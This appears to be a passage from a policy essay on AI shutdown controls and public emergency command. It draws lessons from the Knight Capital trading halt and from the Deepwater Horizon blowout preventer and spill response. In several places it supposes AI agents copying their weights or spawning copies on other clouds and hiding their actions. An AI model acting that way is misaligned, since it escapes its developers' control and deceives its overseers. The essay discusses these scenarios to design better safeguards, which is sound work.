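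A market-wide halt wouldn't have stopped Knight, because its errors didn't make the whole market fall. The SEC's order doesn't mention any exchange or official disconnecting the firm. Forty-five minutes is very little time for an outsider to notice a problem, work out which firm is causing it and get permission to act. Public authority to order a stop is most useful in trading when a problem involves many firms or when one firm can't stop its own trading. For a single malfunction that costs $10 million a minute, an automatic limit inside the firm is much more useful.

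Gruetzemacher's proposed circuit breakers for AI accidents are based directly on market-wide trading halts. An exchange has a convenient number to monitor, but nobody has agreed on an equivalent for AI agents.

### The blowout preventer at Deepwater Horizon

A blowout preventer is a tall stack of valves that sits on top of an oil well, on the seabed in deep water. If oil or gas starts rushing up the well, the crew can close rubber seals or steel rams around the drill pipe. The last resort is the blind shear ram, a pair of blades meant to cut through the pipe and seal the hole. Federal rules required American offshore wells to have a preventer and crews to test it regularly.

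On April 20, 2010, the crew of the Deepwater Horizon was finishing a well for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, under about 5,000 feet of water. According to the commission that President Obama appointed to investigate, the crew misread a pressure test and then missed signs that oil and gas were entering the well. By the time they closed part of the blowout preventer, gas was already above it and rising toward the rig. The explosions and fire killed eleven people.

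The blind shear ram didn't seal the well because the drill pipe had buckled and was no longer centered between the blades. The official investigations disagree about why the pipe buckled. Forensic engineers working for the Coast Guard and the Interior Department thought the force of the flowing well had bent it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board concluded in 2014 that a pressure difference between the inside and outside of the pipe could have buckled it even after the crew had closed the seals around it. The board also found wiring mistakes and battery failures in the preventer's two redundant control units. One unit probably worked only because one of its faults canceled out another.

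The preventer had passed routine tests, but these mainly checked that its parts closed and held pressure, not whether the blades could cut a bent pipe in a well that was already out of control. A developer could make the same mistake by testing its off switch on an idle model. A better test would use an agent that is starting new copies of itself on a partner's cloud while the engineer who built the switch is on vacation. Even after the accident, the Interior Department took until 2016 to adopt a rule requiring a mechanism to position the pipe within reach of the blades, and it gave companies years to comply.

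The Coast Guard thought confusion over who was in charge might also have affected the decision to use the rig's emergency disconnect, which was supposed to close the shear ram and release the rig from the well. It found that one manager was in charge while the rig was attached to a well, and the captain was in charge when it was moving or in an emergency. After the explosions, control didn't pass clearly to the captain, who asked the manager for permission to disconnect. When a crew member did activate the disconnect, it didn't work, so a faster decision might not have saved the rig. A developer should still settle who is in charge before an emergency.

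### BP did the work under a federal commander

The well leaked for 87 days. The Oil Pollution Act of 1990, passed after the Exxon Valdez tanker spill, had already given the company and the government each a role, so they didn't have to argue over who should respond. Under the act, the company responsible for a spill must clean it up and pay for the cleanup and damages, although the law limits damages in some cases. If the company can't or won't pay, the government can draw on a trust fund and recover the money later. BP waived a $75 million limit on damages, and the disaster cost it more than $60 billion.

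A federal on-scene coordinator directs the response to an oil spill. The coordinator is a Coast Guard officer in coastal waters and usually an Environmental Protection Agency official inland. When a spill substantially threatens public health or welfare, the coordinator must direct all federal, state and private efforts to remove it. For the Gulf spill, the government also appointed Coast Guard Admiral Thad Allen as National Incident Commander to coordinate the response nationally.

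BP still supplied most of the equipment and engineering needed to close the well. When reporters asked in May why the government didn't push the company aside, Allen asked what he would replace it with. Although the government was in charge, the national commission found that officials at first lacked the expertise to supervise BP's work on the well. They publicly estimated the leak at 1,000 barrels a day and then at 5,000, but scientists later put it above 50,000.

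The government became more useful after Energy Secretary Steven Chu assembled a team of scientists. When BP closed a new cap on July 15, the pressure in the well was lower than expected. Some officials feared that oil was leaking into the rock below the seabed, which could cause a worse blowout, and they considered reopening the cap. A government scientist, Paul Hsieh, worked overnight on a model that explained the low pressure without a leak, and officials allowed the well to stay shut. BP faced penalties based on how many barrels it spilled, so it had a financial reason to keep the well shut even if that was dangerous. The decision needed someone who understood the evidence and had no financial stake in the outcome.

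AI lawmakers could borrow this division of work fairly directly. The developer would stop its system, supply engineers and pay, while a public officer led the response. The spill also weakens the claim that a required control makes such an officer unnecessary. BP's well had the blowout preventer the law required, but the preventer failed and the country needed a public commander. The commander couldn't quickly make up for that failure, so lawmakers who appoint one still have good reason to require better shutdown controls.

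### Where the comparison with AI fails

BP had one leaking well in a known location, whereas an AI agent might copy its weights to another company's cloud. A developer's own control is therefore less valuable than BP's would have been if it had worked. Public command also has a larger role, since somebody has to deal with the other hosts.

Spill law also assumes that officials can soon identify the company responsible. They usually can when a rig is on fire, but for nine days after the Hugging Face breach began, nobody knew that OpenAI was the company to contact.

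Trading firms have to send their orders through a limited number of exchanges, which know their members and can refuse an order. Exchanges can also cancel some obviously mistaken trades afterward, as they did in a handful of the stocks Knight had disrupted. An AI agent can act through any website or computer it can reach, and no single intermediary handles all of its actions. A cloud provider comes closest to that role, but it has less information than an exchange does and cannot undo a break-in.

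Both industries also had a good idea of what could go wrong. Drillers had feared blowouts for a century, and brokers knew that a typing error or a faulty program could send a ruinous order. Regulators could therefore require a particular valve or a dollar limit. The accidents at Knight and BP were unexpected versions of familiar ones. AI developers face less familiar problems, such as 1,200 test agents sharing a message board, and an agent may hide what it is doing, unlike oil or order software. Regulators could still set a few simple limits for AI, such as automatically stopping any test that contacts an outside address. But nobody can yet write a complete list of such limits, so a developer will more often depend on a person recognizing a problem the rules didn't anticipate.
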